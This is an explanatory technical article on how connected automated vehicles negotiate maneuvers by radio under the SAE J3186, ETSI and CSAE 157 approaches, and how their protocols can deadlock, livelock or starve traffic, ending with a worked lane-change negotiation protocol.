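# How automated vehicles negotiate maneuvers by radio, and how they avoid or escape deadlock

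## What cooperative vehicles exchange, and what it means to be stuck

In cooperative driving automation, automated vehicles use radio messages to plan their driving together. A car that needs to change lanes can request a gap from the car beside it. Cars approaching a junction without traffic lights can agree on which crosses first, and two vans that meet in a narrow street can agree on which one reverses. Engineers call it maneuver coordination when two or more vehicles exchange messages and adjust their driving to make a particular maneuver possible. They hope it will make traffic smoother. The typical problem is that vehicles waiting for each other may wait indefinitely, and engineers put a lot of work into preventing or resolving this.

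### Status messages and what they leave out

The radio link is called V2X, for "vehicle-to-everything". According to *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023), "everything" covers other vehicles (V2V), roadside infrastructure, networks, personal devices and pedestrians. The simplest V2X message is a status message, a short broadcast that a vehicle repeats at least once a second to everyone in range. *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers* (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023) gives two typical uses. A car can warn its driver of a traffic jam around the next bend, or of an emergency stop several vehicles ahead that a truck hides from view.

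SAE International, a US engineering association, defines the Basic Safety Message in its *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2022). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines its own version, the Cooperative Awareness Message. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) note in *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* that both carry much the same information about where the sender is and how it is moving.

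Vehicles send Basic Safety Messages ten times a second. In Europe, the rate depends on how the vehicle moves. Under ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026), a vehicle sends a new message once its heading has changed by more than 4°, its position by more than 4 meters or its speed by more than 0.5 meters per second. The interval between messages is always between 100 milliseconds and one second, and a crowded radio channel can lengthen it within those limits. At 50 km/h a car covers 4 meters in just under 0.3 seconds, so it sends about three messages a second. A stopped car sends one a second, each with the same position and a speed of zero. Receivers do not relay these messages, so a vehicle receives them only from senders within direct radio range.

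A vehicle's status messages give its current position, heading and speed, but neighboring vehicles have to plan for the next few seconds. A car that slows down before a junction may be about to turn or may be giving way, and its status messages can contain the same numbers in both cases. A stationary car's intentions are even harder to infer, because its speed is zero whether it is letting others go first or waiting for them to give way.

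*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit of sharing driving intentions on a simulated highway. Cars that wanted to change lanes asked a neighbor to brake gently and make room. In the baseline runs, each car predicted the traffic around it by assuming that nearby vehicles would hold their current speed. In the comparison runs, it had access to their driving intentions. With 15 vehicles per kilometer of lane, the share of coordinated lane changes that succeeded rose from 57% to 85%. With 25 vehicles, it rose from 41% to 79%, and failed attempts fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour.

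The simulation probably overstates the gain. Its "intentions" came from the same motion model that moved the simulated traffic, and they covered vehicles up to 500 meters ahead. Real cars change their plans, so the information they share would be much less reliable. The simulation also kept simultaneous negotiations at least 500 meters apart, so vehicles never competed for each other's help. Still, it is hard to doubt that sharing intentions helps, because most failures came from traffic that developed differently from the prediction, and knowing other vehicles' plans removes a large part of that error.

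The standards have begun to cover vehicles' future movements too. Vehicles may include a predicted path in ETSI's current status message about once a second. SAE and ETSI have also worked on separate maneuver messages, which let vehicles describe plans and make requests.

### Four classes of cooperation

The usual terms for these steps beyond plain status come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (J3216, current edition 2025), which sorts cooperation into four classes, A to D. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Driving Automation Transportation Systems Management and Operations Strategies and Use Cases* reprints SAE's summary table, with a slogan for each class.

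Class A is status-sharing ("Here I am and what I see"). It includes the Basic Safety Message and reports about third parties. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded online taxonomy that follows the 2021 edition of J3216, gives the example of a roadside unit at a crosswalk that alerts nearby cars to an approaching pedestrian. The sender can also be a human-driven car or a pedestrian with a suitable device.

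In Class B, intent-sharing, a vehicle tells others what it plans to do, as a driver does with a turn signal. The radio message can include a planned trajectory, which is the path and timing the vehicle currently intends to follow. Suppose a car in the middle lane broadcasts that it will start moving left in three seconds. A faster car coming up on the left can slow down early, but it has received no request to do so and doesn't have to reply.

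In Class C, agreement-seeking, which has the slogan "Let's do this together", vehicles also propose what others should do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) uses these proposals to distinguish Class C from Class B, where a vehicle shares its intent by describing only its own plan. For example, a car stuck behind a slow truck sends its neighbor a requested trajectory, the path and timing it would prefer but can drive only if another vehicle gives way. The car that asks is the requesting vehicle, and the neighbor is the cooperating vehicle.

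The answer can be what Häfner and colleagues call explicit or implicit. Under an explicit protocol, the vehicles negotiate over a specific maneuver until each knows that all the others have agreed to it. Under an implicit protocol, the cooperating vehicle changes its planned trajectory to leave room, and the requesting vehicle infers agreement from the change. The implicit form needs fewer exchanges, but the requesting vehicle may be unable to tell agreement from a change made for some other reason.

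Class D is prescriptive cooperation, "I will do as directed." For example, a roadside unit at a highway on-ramp might instruct one car to slow down and another to merge in front of it. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a concept and a test procedure for such a merge. According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), prescriptive cooperation relies on a prior understanding that the vehicle will obey certain commands in certain circumstances, and the commands may come from a transportation authority or the vehicle's own fleet operations center. In the system that *CoSafe* (2026) describes, vehicles upload their state and plans to a roadside unit, which sends a replacement trajectory only to the vehicles it flags as unsafe.

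Even under Class C, an agreement does not guarantee that every vehicle will do what it agreed to do. In FAME's wording, participants "may not follow a planned future action", and each has to drive competently whatever the others do. A tire can burst, a child can run into the road, or a confirmation can get lost. Every vehicle therefore needs a fallback for when negotiation fails, usually to slow down, follow traffic law and, if necessary, stop.

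### Why stopping is safe and can still go wrong

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of guarantees for a system with many interacting parts. Safety means that something bad (here, a collision) never happens, and liveness means that something good (here, every vehicle getting through) eventually happens.

The rule "if in doubt, stop, and stay stopped until the doubt is gone" is safe, provided each vehicle always keeps enough room ahead to brake to a halt. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) bases its safety proof on this idea. Each car in the model has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as possible until it stops. The paper shows that if every car can always carry out its backup plan safely, the whole collection of cars is safe.

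Suppose two cars that follow the rule meet at a one-lane bridge. Each is uncertain whether the other will drive on, so both stop. After that, each can observe only that the other is standing still, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty, so neither ever crosses. The cars never collide, so the rule satisfies safety, but it violates liveness, and making it more cautious would not help.

The protocol of Cai and colleagues goes beyond this rule with an order of precedence and a way to settle conflicts over lane changes. But they prove safety in all traffic conditions and liveness only in sparse traffic. The liveness proof uses a graph of which road segments must clear before traffic on other segments can advance, and in dense traffic these dependencies can form a loop. Both proofs assume a simplified road grid on which every car follows the same protocol and knows the intentions of nearby cars.

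A recording can prove that a collision happened, but not that a car will never get through, because the car might still do so after the recording ends. Engineers therefore use a time limit. In *A-DRIVE*, a protocol for deadlocked vehicles by Aoki and Rajkumar (2022), each vehicle computes a threshold waiting time and starts to act once it has waited longer than that.

Liveness can fail in three ways that look quite different from the roadside:

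- **Deadlock** is a state in which each vehicle in a group waits for another in the group, so none can ever move. The two cars at the bridge are in deadlock.
- **Livelock** is a state in which vehicles keep acting or exchanging messages but none makes progress. If both cars at the bridge back up to let the other through, then both see a clear bridge and drive forward again, they can go on like this indefinitely.
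- **Starvation** is a state in which traffic moves but one vehicle or lane is passed over indefinitely. A car on a side road starves if a steady stream on the main road always has priority.

Ordinary delay differs from all of these. A car behind a broken-down truck is stuck, but the truck is not waiting for the car, and the car can move once the truck is towed. Lu and Kim (2017), in *Autonomous and Connected Intersection Crossing Traffic Management using Discrete-Time Occupancies Trajectory*, treat freedom from deadlock and freedom from starvation as separate properties to prove about their intersection scheme. The distinction matters because a junction that never deadlocks can still keep one lane waiting indefinitely.

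### The four conditions for deadlock

Deadlock became a standard problem in computing when several programs began to share one machine. Edward Coffman and two co-authors set out the classical analysis in 1971. A deadlock over shared resources requires four conditions to hold at once. On the road, the shared resource is the conflict zone, a piece of road that two vehicles need but only one can safely occupy at a time.

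*Exclusive use* means that only one party can use a resource at a time. This condition always holds for road space because two cars cannot physically occupy the same spot, whereas two programs can often read the same file at the same time.

*Hold and wait* means that a party keeps what it has while it waits for more. A car does this whenever it stops inside a junction because the way ahead is full. It can also do this by mistake. Aoki and Rajkumar describe cars that overshoot the stop line because of a control or positioning error and block oncoming traffic, while their software places them outside the junction.

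*No forced removal* means that nobody can take a resource away from its holder. An operating system can kill a program and reclaim its memory, but a car has to drive out of a conflict zone, perhaps backwards and perhaps with other cars close behind. Because reversing a car takes far longer than resending a message, Aoki and Rajkumar reject simply copying the method that computer networks use when messages collide, where each sender waits for a random time and tries again.

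*Circular wait.* The parties form a ring, each waiting for something that the next one holds.

Since a deadlock needs all four, taking away any one of them is enough to prevent it.

### Four cars in one crossing

Picture a crossing of two roads where traffic keeps to the right, and divide the shared square into quarters. Four cars arrive together, one from each side, and all want to go straight on. The northbound car drives on the eastern side of its road, so it enters the southeast quarter and then needs the northeast quarter. The same reasoning gives the path of each of the others:

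| Car | Quarter it occupies | Quarter it needs next | Car in its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | Southeast | Northeast | Westbound |
| Westbound | Northeast | Northwest | Southbound |
| Southbound | Northwest | Southwest | Eastbound |
| Eastbound | Southwest | Southeast | Northbound |

Each car found its first quarter empty and drove in, then found the next quarter full and stopped. No car made an unsafe move at any point. A wait-for graph makes the result visible. Draw a dot for each vehicle and an arrow from each vehicle to the one it is waiting for:

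northbound → westbound → southbound → eastbound → northbound

The arrows form a closed loop, which is the deadlock. Without the eastbound car, the chain ends at the southbound car, which can then drive out through the southwest quarter, followed by the westbound car and then the northbound one. Three cars in the crossing are therefore only a short queue, but adding the fourth blocks them all permanently. A fifth car that pulls up behind the eastbound one adds an arrow to the graph but does not become part of the loop. It is also stuck, and removing it would not free any of the others, though it would make it easier for the eastbound car to reverse.

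A loop proves deadlock here because each car has only one way forward. If the northbound car could also turn right and leave the crossing directly from the southeast quarter, the loop would no longer prove deadlock. When vehicles have more than one option, they are stuck only if all of each vehicle's options are blocked by other stuck vehicles.

The same loop can form while the crossing is empty. In many countries, drivers must give way to traffic from the right. If four cars stop at their lines together, the northbound car has to give way to the westbound one, the westbound to the southbound, the southbound to the eastbound, and the eastbound to the northbound. Aoki and Rajkumar describe a similar deadlock under a first-come, first-served rule. The vehicles arrive almost simultaneously, and small errors in their clocks or positions lead each one to rank itself below the others.

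These cars are waiting for each other's decision, and none of them occupies road that another needs, so the fix is simple. A tie-break, a rule that picks one vehicle when the main priority rule does not, can let one car go forward without any car having to reverse.

### What the remedies attack

Exclusive use is the one condition that engineers cannot remove without building a bridge, but they can reduce how often it constrains vehicles. Some intersection schemes keep vehicles on conflicting routes from being in the junction at the same time, while others divide the area into cells. Lu and Kim track the rectangle each vehicle will occupy at each moment, so two vehicles conflict only if their rectangles overlap in both space and time.

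Reservations are meant to prevent hold and wait. A reservation lets a vehicle occupy specific conflict zones at specific times, and the vehicle obtains it for the whole crossing before entering. Human drivers do something similar when they stay out of a junction until their exit is clear. In the four-car example, the northbound car would have had to reserve both the southeast and northeast quarters before leaving its line. This protection depends on vehicles keeping to their reserved times, and Lu and Kim assume they do so precisely.

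Recovery procedures address the condition that no vehicle can be forced to give up its conflict zone. They choose one vehicle and have it back out, which in effect takes its zone away with the vehicle's cooperation. An authority with Class D powers could order the vehicle to back out.

Priority rules and schedule checks are meant to prevent circular wait. If every vehicle uses the same ranking and the ranking has no ties, the arrows can only point up the list, so they cannot form a loop. A related method in computing is to number the resources and make every process claim them in ascending order. The quarters of the crossing can be numbered 1 to 4, counterclockwise from the southeast. The northbound, westbound and southbound cars then drive from a lower number to a higher one. The eastbound car drives from 4 to 1, so it has to obtain quarter 1 before it may enter quarter 4. While the northbound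 car is in quarter 1, the eastbound car waits behind its line and blocks nobody, so the loop cannot form.

That solution to deadlock can cause starvation. A steady stream of northbound traffic could keep quarter 1 busy and hold up the eastbound lane indefinitely, unless the scheme guarantees that lane a turn. Recovering from deadlock can instead lead to livelock. If all four cars detect the deadlock at the same moment and back out, they will find the crossing empty and drive in again, and without a tie-break they will keep repeating this.

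## What the SAE, ETSI and Chinese standards specify

Two cars can negotiate only if they use the same messages and interpret them the same way. SAE International published a standard for maneuver messages, J3186, in March 2023. ETSI published a preparatory study in April 2024 and has been drafting its standard. The China Society of Automotive Engineers has its own standard, CSAE 157.

Häfner and colleagues point out that SAE and ETSI approach negotiation differently. Under SAE's standard, a vehicle opens a session and asks the vehicles in it to agree to a maneuver. Under ETSI's concept, vehicles keep broadcasting where they plan to drive and where they would rather drive, and others change their plans if they are willing to help.

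### ETSI's trajectories and four rules

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) draws on French, German and European research projects. It is a technical report, so nobody has to comply with it. The requirements will come in a separate specification, TS 103 561, which ETSI was writing in 2023. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, still cite its January 2025 draft (version 0.0.9).

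Developers have begun testing maneuver messages without waiting for the final text. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* reports proving-ground tests of a prototype car with an automated highway driving system. The car exchanged maneuver messages with a second car and slowed down to let it cut in.

The study uses three kinds of trajectory. Suppose a car on an on-ramp draws level with a highway car that has priority. The ramp car's planned trajectory is to brake before the ramp ends, and its requested trajectory is to merge ahead of the highway car without braking. The highway car can also act first by broadcasting an alternative trajectory, which it offers to drive to help another vehicle. In this case, it would slow down to open a gap.

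Four rules govern what the vehicles do with these trajectories:

1. A vehicle starts the process by broadcasting its intent and its planned trajectory.
2. Planned trajectories have to be free of conflicts.
3. If vehicles detect a conflict, traffic law decides who must adapt. The vehicle with lower priority has to change its plan, for example by slowing down, and may also send a requested trajectory. The vehicle with priority may change its own plan if it finds that acceptable.
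4. If a conflict persists, the vehicles must understand the situation differently. All of them then use a fallback, typically slowing down, whatever their priority.

Rule 3 also makes the vehicle with lower priority the requesting vehicle and the one with higher priority the cooperating vehicle. The requesting vehicle is therefore asking for a favor, and if no vehicle grants it, ordinary traffic law still applies.

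A conflict means that two vehicles' planned trajectories would make them collide or bring them too close together. ETSI gives half a second to a collision as an example of "too close", but lets each vehicle set its own safety threshold, so a conflict can persist when the thresholds differ. Suppose the ramp car accepts a margin of just under one second and the highway car requires more than one. The ramp car detects no conflict, so it has no reason to yield under rule 3. The highway car detects a conflict and relies on the ramp car to resolve it. Rule 4 is meant to break this impasse, but if both cars slow down equally, the same conflict may persist at a lower speed.

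### How a vehicle accepts a request

In the basic version of the concept, acceptance is implicit. The cooperating vehicle checks whether the requested trajectory collides with its own plan. If so, it looks for a new plan that would make room and estimates how much that plan would disadvantage it. If the disadvantage is small enough, it broadcasts the new plan, and the requesting vehicle adopts the trajectory it requested as its new plan.

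This implicit acceptance suits how European V2X generally works. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Framework; Basic principles; Release 2* (2026) describes a model in which vehicles share data without knowing who is in range or expecting receivers to do anything in particular. The framework does not currently require a session layer, the part of the communication software that would track a continuing exchange between particular vehicles.

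However, if the other car's plan doesn't change, the requesting car can't tell whether the other car refused, never received the request, or is still calculating. ETSI therefore describes an extension in which each trajectory has an identification number, and the cooperating vehicle can explicitly accept or decline a specific trajectory by its number. The study also allows for counterproposals, with one partner or several. Negotiating with several partners could find the best outcome for everyone involved, but it takes several rounds of messages.

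In one of ETSI's examples, a car in the right lane wants to overtake a line of slower vehicles and asks a car in the middle lane for room. The middle car can refuse, slow down, or try to move to the left lane, but to move it must first ask a car there. If it chooses to move, its answer to the right-lane car depends on the left-lane car's answer. A wait-for graph records dependencies of this kind.

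The example also includes a tie-break. If cars in the left and right lanes want the same gap in the middle lane and have equal rights to it, the one that broadcast its intent first gets it. This is another first-come, first-served rule, so cars can disagree about which of two nearly simultaneous events came first, a weakness Aoki and Rajkumar found at intersections.

### The cooperation cost

In the extended version, a vehicle attaches a cooperation cost to every trajectory it broadcasts. The cost is a number between −1 and 1 that indicates how good or bad the trajectory is for the sender.

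A vehicle assigns a cost of −1 to the best trajectory it could drive if every other equipped vehicle did whatever this vehicle wanted. It can find this trajectory by planning as if the others did not exist. It assigns a cost of 1 to the trajectory that takes the most effort it would ever make for someone else. Because this second trajectory may be hard to find, ETSI lets the vehicle set the reference point by taking its internal cost for its current trajectory and adding a constant or multiplying by a constant factor. The vehicle then rates every other trajectory relative to these two reference points.

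ETSI deliberately sets no formula for the comparison. The simplest choice would be a straight line:

cooperation cost = 2 × (c − b) / (m − b) − 1

Here *c* is the vehicle's internal cost for the trajectory, *b* is its internal cost for the best possible trajectory, and *m* is the highest internal cost it will accept to help another vehicle. Suppose *b* is 20 and *m* is 60. A planned trajectory with an internal cost of 30 gets a cooperation cost of −0.5, a requested trajectory at 22 gets −0.9, and an alternative trajectory at 50 gets 0.5. The requested trajectory always has the lowest cost of the three and the alternative the highest, because a vehicle requests only what improves its situation, and helping another vehicle always means accepting a higher cost than that of its own plan.

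Other vehicles can also use the cost of the planned trajectory to judge whether the sender is a likely partner. A negative cost means the sender is doing well and is willing to help, a positive cost means it needs help, and a cost of zero means it neither seeks nor offers help.

Under ETSI's approach, a vehicle chooses between competing requests by comparing how much each would reduce the requester's trajectory cost. Suppose an accident closes the right lane of a highway. A car in that lane wants to move into the middle lane in front of a cooperating vehicle, and another car wants to change into the same space. Without help, the car in the closed lane will have to stop in front of the obstacle, so its planned trajectory has a much higher cost than its requested one. The cooperating vehicle accepts that car's request and declines the other. The comparison is only a rough guide, because manufacturers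 calculate costs differently and two cars can assign different costs to the same trajectory.

### What the ETSI message contains

The study proposes a Maneuver Coordination Message that holds one of two containers. Vehicles use the Vehicle Maneuver Container to describe their own plans. It gives the sender's current position and up to 16 trajectories, the first of which is always the planned one. Each trajectory has an identification number and a cooperation cost, and can be labeled as, for example, an offer, an acceptance, a refusal or an emergency. The container can also state whether the vehicle's software currently controls its speed, its steering or both. The second container holds advice on what other vehicles should do.

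The trajectories reach about 30 seconds into the future. ETSI's proposal describes them relative to the lanes, which makes lane changes explicit, unlike a list of points with times. One coordinate, *x*, measures distance along the center line of a lane, and the other, *y*, measures distance to the side of it. The message gives *x* as a polynomial in time and *y* as a polynomial in *x*. A car that drives down the middle of its lane at 25 meters per second has *x*(t) = 25t and *y* = 0. The receiver can get the speed by differentiating *x*(t). When the vehicle changes lanes, the description switches to the new lane.

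This format works only if the receiver can match the sender's description of the lanes to its own map, which may differ from the sender's. The trajectory ends with an absolute position, which the receiver can use to check the match. Car parks often have no lanes, in which case the vehicles use a list of points with times instead. Small position errors affect this format less than they affect a list of points, but a large enough error can still place the sender in the wrong lane.

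Vehicles may use a radio identifier only for a limited time, and an agreement is hard to maintain if a vehicle changes its identifier partway through. ETSI suggests that vehicles might keep the same identifier for a set period while they carry out a maneuver together, but it leaves the method to later work.

### Advice and instructions from the roadside

ETSI's early work on maneuver coordination covered only negotiation between vehicles. Correa, Alms and colleagues, in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*, proposed adding support from roadside infrastructure. The 2024 study includes this support as roadside advice. A roadside unit monitors an area through its own sensors and the messages it receives, then suggests a maneuver to each of several vehicles. The vehicles accept or decline in their own messages. If one declines, the unit can send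 revised advice.

In one example, a car turning left at a four-way crossing has to give way to a stream of oncoming traffic. The roadside unit advises an oncoming car to slow down and open a gap. The turning car doesn't need a radio, because a camera can pick up its turn signal, and it waits until it can see for itself that the gap is large enough. If the oncoming car ignores the advice, the turning car keeps waiting.

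Every vehicle remains responsible for its own safety, which restricts what a roadside unit can suggest. Bad advice to slow down is unlikely to endanger a car that follows it, but bad advice to drive closer to the car in front could. A roadside unit would therefore have to meet much higher demands to suggest shorter gaps.

In the prescriptive class, the sender needs special permission from the relevant authority. The sender could be a police motorcycle intercepting a car, a roadside unit, or a control center supervising driverless vehicles. For roadside units, ETSI sketches a scale of purposes that begins with police interceptions at level 0. Safety, emergency services and winter maintenance follow, and public transport priority is at level 7. Local traffic management, at level 5, may be mandatory or advisory.

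In ETSI's most detailed example, a car enters a highway through an exit ramp, against the traffic. The roadside unit orders the car to stop at the side of the road and checks whether the surrounding cars are suitably placed to help. If they are, the unit orders them to stop as well, tells the first car to reverse or turn around, and then releases the others. The procedure closely resembles recovery from deadlock.

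Even here, the roadside unit only sends messages, and the vehicle decides whether to carry them out. ETSI says a vehicle that refuses will need to justify its refusal, and that the law might require it to record its reasons. If the vehicle has no suitable radio, or the other vehicles are in the wrong places, the roadside unit can only alert the road operator, who may have to send a patrol.

### SAE's request and response

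SAE J3186, *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service*, defines use cases, requirements, messages and protocols for exchanges between vehicles. The March 2023 text is the first edition, and the British Standards Institution's catalog lists it as current. Unlike the ETSI study, it does not cover negotiation with roadside units or control centers.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the protocol from a 2022 version of the standard. The requesting vehicle sends a message that lists the participants and the maneuver each should perform. Each participant replies that it agrees or disagrees. If all agree, the maneuver begins, and a single refusal ends the negotiation. The maneuver is complete once every participant reports that its part is done. The sender can address one vehicle, a group of nearby vehicles or everyone in range.

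Ambulances, police cars and other special vehicles use a second protocol, which has no negotiation. ETSI's prescriptive class serves a similar purpose but keeps a negotiation phase in which the law could require vehicles to accept.

SAE distinguishes between who starts a session and who has to move. The vehicle that opens the session is the host vehicle, and the others are remote vehicles. Any vehicle that has to carry out part of the maneuver is an executant. An affected vehicle carries out no part of it but still has to respond. For example, a slow car might change lanes so that a faster car can pass. SAE treats the lane change and the pass as two sub-maneuvers with a different executant for each. The message states which vehicles each sub-maneuver affects, when it takes place and how the executant will move.

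It also states which part of the road the executant will occupy, the "target road resource". ETSI's study, which includes a short comparison with J3186, lists three ways to describe it: the position of a box-shaped area, a box defined by the one or two vehicles next to it, or a trajectory. ETSI's own concept uses only trajectories. Defining the box by neighboring vehicles is convenient on a highway, where a car usually needs a gap behind a particular truck, for example, and the gap's coordinates matter little. An SAE request of this kind is for a piece of road for a certain time, so an accepted request is much like a reservation.

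The exchange has three phases: awareness, negotiation and execution. Vehicles can broadcast their intentions during awareness, but SAE makes this optional, according to Molina-Masegosa and colleagues. Their 2026 implementation follows SAE's guidelines and uses separate messages for intent, request, response, confirmation and execution status. They had to design the cancellation procedure themselves because the standard describes cancellation only in general terms. Monteuuis and colleagues write that a participant may cancel a maneuver already in progress, for example because of a flat tire.

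A vehicle may take part in several SAE sessions at once, and each session has its own number so that responses don't get mixed up. Monteuuis and colleagues show how an attacker could exploit this by negotiating separately with two cars and directing both to the same place at the same time. Each request looks plausible to the car that receives it. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because they prove only who sent a message and that nobody altered it, not that its content is true or sensible. The paper recommends that receivers check requests against their cameras, their maps and other vehicles' messages.

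### The Chinese standard and a comparison

CSAE 157 is an application-layer standard. It defines the content of messages that carry vehicles' intentions and requests, and leaves their transmission by radio to other standards. Monteuuis and colleagues list it beside the SAE and ETSI documents as having the same purpose, but each has its own specifications, so a car that follows one cannot be expected to understand a request that follows another.

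The SAE and ETSI documents differ on most of the points that matter in a negotiation:

| | SAE J3186 | ETSI study |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Published standard, first edition, March 2023 | Technical report, April 2024, with a specification in draft |
| Who can start a negotiation | A vehicle | A vehicle, a roadside unit or a control center |
| Planned trajectories | Optional | Always part of a vehicle's maneuver message |
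| Content of a request | A part for each participant to perform, with the road space it needs | The trajectory the requesting vehicle would prefer |
| How others accept | Each participant agrees or disagrees | A changed planned trajectory, with an explicit answer as an extension |
| Weighing of interests | Each participant decides for itself | Each vehicle decides for itself, with cooperation costs as a guide |
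| Special authority | Special vehicles do not negotiate | Authorized senders can issue instructions |
| When circumstances change | A participant can send a cancellation | Vehicles broadcast updated plans and may need a new request |

The two organizations intend to harmonize their work, and ETSI's study says TS 103 561 will take the differences into account. But the differences are large. A car that relies on implicit acceptance may change its plan and treat the negotiation as finished while a car following the SAE standard is still waiting for an answer.

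### What implementers have to decide

Both documents describe how vehicles exchange messages in far more detail than how they make decisions. One decision they leave open is which vehicles to ask. ETSI's broadcasts partly remove the need to choose, since every receiver can check whether a requested trajectory affects it. An SAE request lists its participants, so the requesting vehicle has to choose them first. In the implementation by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, it always asks the car directly behind the gap in the target lane. They also had to define when a request is worth making. A car asks only if the lane change would benefit it, it cannot make the change comfortably without help, and neither car would have to brake harder than 3 meters per second squared.

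The cooperating vehicle has a similar choice, because ETSI tells it to accept if the cost is "low enough" but gives no threshold. A manufacturer could set the threshold so low that its cars almost never accept, and they would still follow all four rules.

Deciding when to cancel is hard because traffic fluctuates, and a maneuver that looks impossible at one moment can look possible again shortly afterwards. Canceling too early abandons maneuvers that would have worked, while waiting too long occupies two vehicles that could be helping others. In the design by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, the requesting vehicle cancels once it no longer has a reason to change lanes. Only that vehicle sends cancellations, which is narrower than the SAE protocol as Monteuuis and colleagues describe it.

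ETSI also leaves open where one negotiation ends and the next begins. A car entering a roundabout needs two others to give way briefly, but to reach its exit as quickly as possible, it needs help from a changing set of cars all the way around. According to the study, the standard will have to define the limits of a single joint action, and the industry may have to agree on a separate implementation for each use case.

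### Deadlock in the texts

ETSI's study contains no requirement on deadlock or livelock. It never mentions livelock, and it uses the word "deadlock" twice, each time for a traffic problem that a roadside unit could relieve. In one, a car waits to turn left across dense oncoming traffic. In the other, traffic in a lane without priority cannot get onto a busier road. Strictly speaking, both are cases of starvation, because the traffic with priority keeps moving.

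The four rules also permit deadlock in the strict sense. In the earlier example, four cars stop at an empty crossing where each has to give way to the car on its right. Rule 3 requires every car to yield, so each one plans to stay at its line. These plans do not conflict, so the cars comply with rule 2, the fallback in rule 4 never applies, and the cars can wait forever without breaking any rule.

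Requested trajectories can break the deadlock, but not reliably. The northbound car could ask the westbound car to give up its priority, and the westbound car might well agree, since it cannot move anyway. In the basic version of the concept, however, a stationary car that agrees to keep waiting has no change of plan to broadcast, so the northbound car may never learn of the agreement. Explicit answers solve this problem, but the cars can still deadlock. If all four ask the car on their right to yield and all four accept, each has promised to wait for the car on its left, which creates the same loop in the opposite direction. The vehicles need a rule for who asks first or which request takes precedence, and the study does not provide one for this situation.

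In the SAE protocol, one refusal ends the negotiation. No car has to take part against its will, but any participant can block the maneuver. Monteuuis and colleagues include a vehicle that refuses every request among the attacks they examine, and they note that others can recognize it only after it has refused many times. They suggest a detector that looks for repeated refusals within a short window, such as five seconds. Such a detector could also flag an honest car that is boxed in and has no room to give. Whether the refusals are malicious or honest, the requesting car does not get the gap it needs. As they describe it, the protocol does not limit how often a car can be refused or how soon it may ask again.

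## How two vehicles negotiate a lane change

Engineers at Miguel Hernandez University in Elche, Spain, and Toyota's InfoTech Labs in California have designed a protocol for highway lane changes that settles the decisions SAE and ETSI leave open. *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2024) presented a first version, and the group has revised it since. The protocol is a state machine, so a car is always in one of a few states, and that state determines which messages it sends and which events move it to another state.

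### From request to lane change

Most of the time, a car is in the intent-sharing state. It broadcasts its planned trajectory for the next few seconds and has no commitment to any other car. When it needs help, it sends a request to one neighbor and repeats it every 100 milliseconds until the neighbor answers or a negotiation timeout expires. Most of the group's studies set this timeout to one second, but *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) uses half a second.

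The protocol has no message for refusing. A car that declines sends its next ordinary message within 100 milliseconds, and the requesting car treats that as a refusal. Silence therefore suggests that a message was lost, whereas in the basic version of ETSI's concept it could equally mean a refusal.

A car that accepts the request sends a response every 100 milliseconds. When the requesting car receives the first response, it enters its execution state and sends confirmations at the same rate. The cooperating car enters execution when it receives the first confirmation. It then starts to brake and sends status messages every 100 milliseconds. Both cars keep transmitting until the maneuver ends, and each message shows that its sender is still taking part.

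Execution ends when the requesting car has changed lanes or canceled, or when an execution timeout expires. Both cars then return to intent sharing.

Requests, responses, confirmations and status messages all carry the identifiers of both cars, the maneuver's number, and the times when the requesting car started the process and plans to finish. The cooperating car can use these two times to work out the same deadlines as the requesting car.

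### When a car asks for help

A car has a reason to change lanes if traffic in the next lane is moving at a speed closer to the car's desired speed. Before sending a request, the car uses its prediction of the next five seconds to check whether help would be of benefit and whether the lane change would keep both cars within the comfort limit of 3 meters per second squared. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also require that neither car is already in another negotiation and that enough time remains to negotiate and carry out the maneuver.

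The cooperating car brakes more gently than the limit allows. It slows at 2 meters per second squared for one second and then holds its speed, about 7 km/h slower than before. The requesting car has this information in advance and includes it in its prediction.

### A negotiation in seconds

Suppose a car catches up with a truck and wants to move left, where another car is slightly too close behind the gap. The requesting car plans to finish in 4 seconds. If every message arrives at the first attempt and each car answers in the next 100-millisecond slot, the exchange runs like this:

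| Seconds | Requesting car | Cooperating car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Sends its first request | Shares its plans as usual |
| 0.1 | Repeats the request | Accepts and sends its first response |
| 0.2 | Sends its first confirmation | Repeats the response |
| 0.3 | Repeats the confirmation | Starts braking and sends its first status message |
| 1.3 | Repeats the confirmation | Stops braking and holds its new speed |
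| 4.0 | Finds the gap large enough and changes lanes | Repeats the status message |
| 4.1 | Shares its plans as usual | Learns that the maneuver is over |

The planned finish can be at most 5 seconds after the start, because the cars plan their trajectories no further ahead. The execution timeout comes 3 seconds after the planned finish, to allow for traffic that develops a little differently than expected. In this example it expires at 7 seconds, and in the longest possible case at 8. If the requesting car is still behind the truck then, both cars abandon the maneuver.

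By the time of the lane change, braking has put the cooperating car only 6.4 meters, a little more than a car length, behind where it would have been at its old speed. If the maneuver lasted until the timeout, the difference would be 12.4 meters. Such braking can enlarge a gap that is nearly big enough, but it cannot open one in a tightly packed lane. This is one reason cars in very dense traffic have fewer opportunities to request cooperation in the group's simulations.

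### Which neighbor to ask

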